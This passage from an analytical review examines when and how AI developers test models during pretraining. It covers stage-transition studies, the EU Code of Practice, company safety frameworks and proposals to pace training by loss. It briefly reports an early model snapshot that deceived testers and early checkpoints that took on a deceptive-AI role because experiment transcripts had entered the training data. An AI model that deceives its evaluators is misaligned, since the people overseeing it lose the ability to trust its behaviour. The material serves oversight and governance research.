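
In all of these language-model experiments, researchers timed the change by token count or by a scheduled phase of training. No one appears to have published an experiment that involved detecting a stage during a pretraining run and changing the training in response. Two studies come closer, because the researchers first located a transition and then compared changes made before and after it.

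Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT. Between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps, some attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The model's scores on difficult grammar tests improved soon afterwards. To find out whether this attention pattern mattered, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

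$$L(x)=L_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j).$$

$D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between word $i$ and one of those words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages this attention. When the penalty stayed on throughout training, the model didn't learn difficult grammar. Its loss also dropped suddenly at about step 6,000, which suggested that it had found another useful strategy that normally competes with grammatical attention.

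The researchers then removed the penalty at different points. Models trained with it for only the first 3,000 steps were better than ordinary ones at step 100,000, although this advantage faded with longer training. Keeping the penalty past the transition near step 6,000 caused lasting damage and prevented grammatical attention from developing properly. The worst time to remove it was during the transition.

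This is the best evidence from language-model pretraining that the effect of a change can depend on its timing relative to a measured transition. The result concerns grammar in a small model, and the researchers identified the transition in earlier runs before choosing when to lift the penalty. The transition was a particularly bad time to alter training, which complicates the idea that such a window is a good time to act.

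Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, studied a transition during reinforcement learning, after pretraining, and applied the same change for the same number of steps before, during and after it. The model, which had 8 billion parameters, answered questions about videos. Xu shuffled the frames and recorded how often the model's answers stayed the same, as a sign that it was ignoring the order of events. This share rose from about 76% to 91% in two runs with different seeds, mostly between steps 16 and 24.

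Xu then resumed training from checkpoints of one run, adding a penalty for correct answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. After 50 steps, the share of unchanged answers was 60% when the penalty began before the transition and about 74–78% when it began during the transition. The share stayed around 78–88% when the penalty began afterwards. Xu interprets these results as evidence of a critical window for intervention.

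These figures are weaker evidence for a window than they appear. The model already ignored the frame order more often at the later starting points, so part of the difference existed before the penalty began. In another run, Xu applied the same penalty from the first step, and the share still rose to about 89% before falling to 67% within 150 steps. Applying the penalty early therefore did not reliably prevent the shortcut, and a model could partly unlearn it given more time.

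## How training runs are checked in practice

Published rules for testing models during development tie tests to amounts of compute, elapsed time, capability gains and release dates, not to plateaus, probes or recall circuits. As a result, developers often test at different times from those the research would suggest.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed of these rules are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Act's rules for such models took effect in August 2025 and that the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

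The rules on testing are in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the same institute hosts online. They apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. This threshold decides which models the rules cover, not when anyone tests them. Companies that sign have two testing duties:

- They run lighter tests throughout a model's life, which can be automated. Each company chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them. It can define them by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things.
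- They carry out a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market, and again if something seriously undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. Unless an exception applies, outside evaluators take part.

During pretraining, only the lighter tests are required, and the company decides how many to run and how far apart to space them. It could schedule one just after a transition it found in earlier runs, but it doesn't have to.

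The Code's rule for stopping does apply during pretraining. A company may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must act in advance if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be. But it must define its risk levels mainly by what a model can do. If a probe found dangerous knowledge that a checkpoint couldn't yet use, the checkpoint might not have reached a higher risk level, but the finding could give the company reason to foresee that it would.

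In a full assessment, evaluators have to make a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities, for example by fine-tuning it or improving the prompts. Lighter tests are exempt from this requirement, which is a weakness because a base model needs such help more than a finished one. It has learned to continue text rather than answer questions, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. A low score from an automated quiz at a pretraining checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

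### What the company frameworks measure

Several developers have their own safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR found that every policy it studied sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and commits the company to testing whether its models are getting close. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the versions in force in November 2025: 2.2 for Anthropic, 2 for OpenAI and 3.0 for Google DeepMind. These three frameworks differ in what triggers a test.

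Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model's results on automated tests in risky subjects corresponded to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power.

OpenAI's first draft, from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, including during training. Version 2 is organised around deployment and covers the frontier models OpenAI plans to release, along with major new agents, even if only its own staff will use them. Google DeepMind's first version, from 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.0 relies on early-warning tests, which should raise an alert if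 a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

Anthropic's rule compared a new model's compute with that of the last model Anthropic had assessed, and did not set a schedule for testing during a run. If a new run used eight times as much compute as the earlier model, with equally efficient methods, it would reach the fourfold threshold halfway through training, and the rule would require no full assessment before then.

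This makes sense if the aim is to catch a model more dangerous than any before it, since a checkpoint weaker than a model already in public use adds little risk. The argument for developmental windows concerns the earlier part of training, when the new model is still learning things its predecessor already knew.

Compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, defends compute thresholds as a trigger for closer examination, not as the only basis for regulation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objects that laws built around such thresholds largely assume that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies have turned to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including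 some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ operations, so a trigger set at that level would have missed them.

### Tests on unfinished models

The best-known tests of intermediate snapshots used snapshots taken after pretraining. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the outside group Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and advised against releasing it because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic described this in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The snapshot could already hold conversations and pursue goals set by the testers, which a base model does unreliably.

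The same system card also reports a problem that did come from pretraining. Some early snapshots took on the role of a deceptive AI when a prompt resembled transcripts from one of Anthropic's own experiments, because those transcripts had entered the pretraining data. Anthropic noticed and corrected the behaviour during later training. It could in principle have found the behaviour sooner by prompting pretraining checkpoints with the opening of such a transcript, but only if it had suspected the problem. Removing the transcripts from the data beforehand would have been simpler than either approach.

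### Using loss to decide when to slow down

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a trigger that developers could apply during pretraining (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He argues that companies should compare their models by log-perplexity, the average loss per token. He expects new and transformative abilities once OpenAI's measure falls to about 0.68–0.70, though he writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Under his proposal, developers would agree on log-perplexity limits and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding or monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

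This resembles Kendiukhov's suggestion about critical values of the loss, but Pachocki's version doesn't link the loss to particular abilities. A limit on total loss also can't show whether a model has learned a given fact or relation.

Developers may have little time to prepare for such a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Successive models would have taken about 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but would take about seven weeks at the recent one.

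In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A check that ended with pretraining would miss most of the difference between them. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning.

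Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. Only the second has fallen below a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem if every company used the same text.

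A company could also manipulate the loss measurement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model that never used the letter "Z" could still be extremely capable. It would predict ordinary text less well, so its loss could stay above a permitted minimum. The three authors think a limit on loss would be useful as part of a larger system, but they prefer other ways of slowing development.

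In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation required better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time. The decision did not involve a measurement taken during a run, and no incident prompted it. The company stopped when stopping is easiest, before it had spent any compute on the run and before the model had learned anything.

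### An illustration: a run of 100 days

The following figures are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the problem, not a description of any company's run. A developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens over 100 days, at a steady 200 billion tokens a day. If the transitions found in smaller models came after the same number of tokens, the developer would reach them very early:

| What smaller models had learned | Tokens | Time into the assumed run |
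|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, in small transformers | 2.5–5 billion | 18–36 minutes |
| About 80% of a set of mostly common English facts, in OLMo | 209 billion | 25 hours |
| 80% of tested facts whose answers are people's names, in OLMo | 293 billion | 35 hours |

Token counts don't transfer reliably between training setups, so these times could be far off. If the timing depended on the share of training completed instead, the second row would fall around day 12, because 209 billion tokens was an eighth of the OLMo training that the researchers studied. A developer who first tested the model on day 20 would miss all three under either assumption.

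The EU's Code gives 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, as an appropriate period for most full evaluations. If deciding what to do with the results takes two more days, a checkpoint saved on day 10 and sent for a full evaluation leads to a decision on day 40. By then the model has trained on another 6 trillion tokens. That is 20 days too late to start adding safety data at 20% of training, one of the starting points researchers have tested. For any checkpoint saved after day 70, the decision would come after the run had finished.

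The developer could pause training while waiting, but a single pause would make the run 30% longer. Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Or the developer could keep training and return to the day-10 checkpoint if the results were bad, which would waste 30 days of computing. An automated test that took six hours would avoid most of the delay or wasted computing, because the model would train on only 50 billion more tokens in the meantime, or 0.25% of the run.

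The amount of computation needed depends on the kind of test. Running a model on a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so a quiz of 10 million tokens would use about one six-millionth of the computation in the assumed run. A developer could give the quiz at hundreds of checkpoints with little added computation. Fine-tuning each checkpoint to answer questions before the quiz would take much more. If that required 10 billion tokens, it would add 0.05% of the run's computation per checkpoint, or 7.7% in total for as many checkpoints as a Pythia model has.

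Studies with human participants are harder still to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices work through a simulation of key steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. A company can't organise that for every checkpoint. It could reserve such studies for the end and use quicker tests during the run, which is roughly what the Code expects. How well this works depends on whether the quicker tests detect changes that deserve a closer look.

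### Who gets to see a checkpoint

Outsiders can run probes only if a developer gives them access to the model's internals. Under the Code, evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to activations, gradients, raw outputs and relevant training data. With these they could use most of the methods researchers have applied to Pythia and OLMo. But the requirement applies to the full assessment, so an outside evaluator may not see the model until pretraining is over.

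Outside reviews of company risk reports also rely on what the company chooses to share. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted that the report depended substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026)). METR was able to ask more than two dozen questions about it. Such reports also reach the public late. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August 2026 edition covered events only up to 15 July, a delay he thinks would have seemed acceptable a year earlier. In the illustration, a month is almost a third of the run.

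Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at frontier companies. They could test checkpoints during a run if the company saved enough early checkpoints and the evaluators had decided in advance which knowledge to test for.
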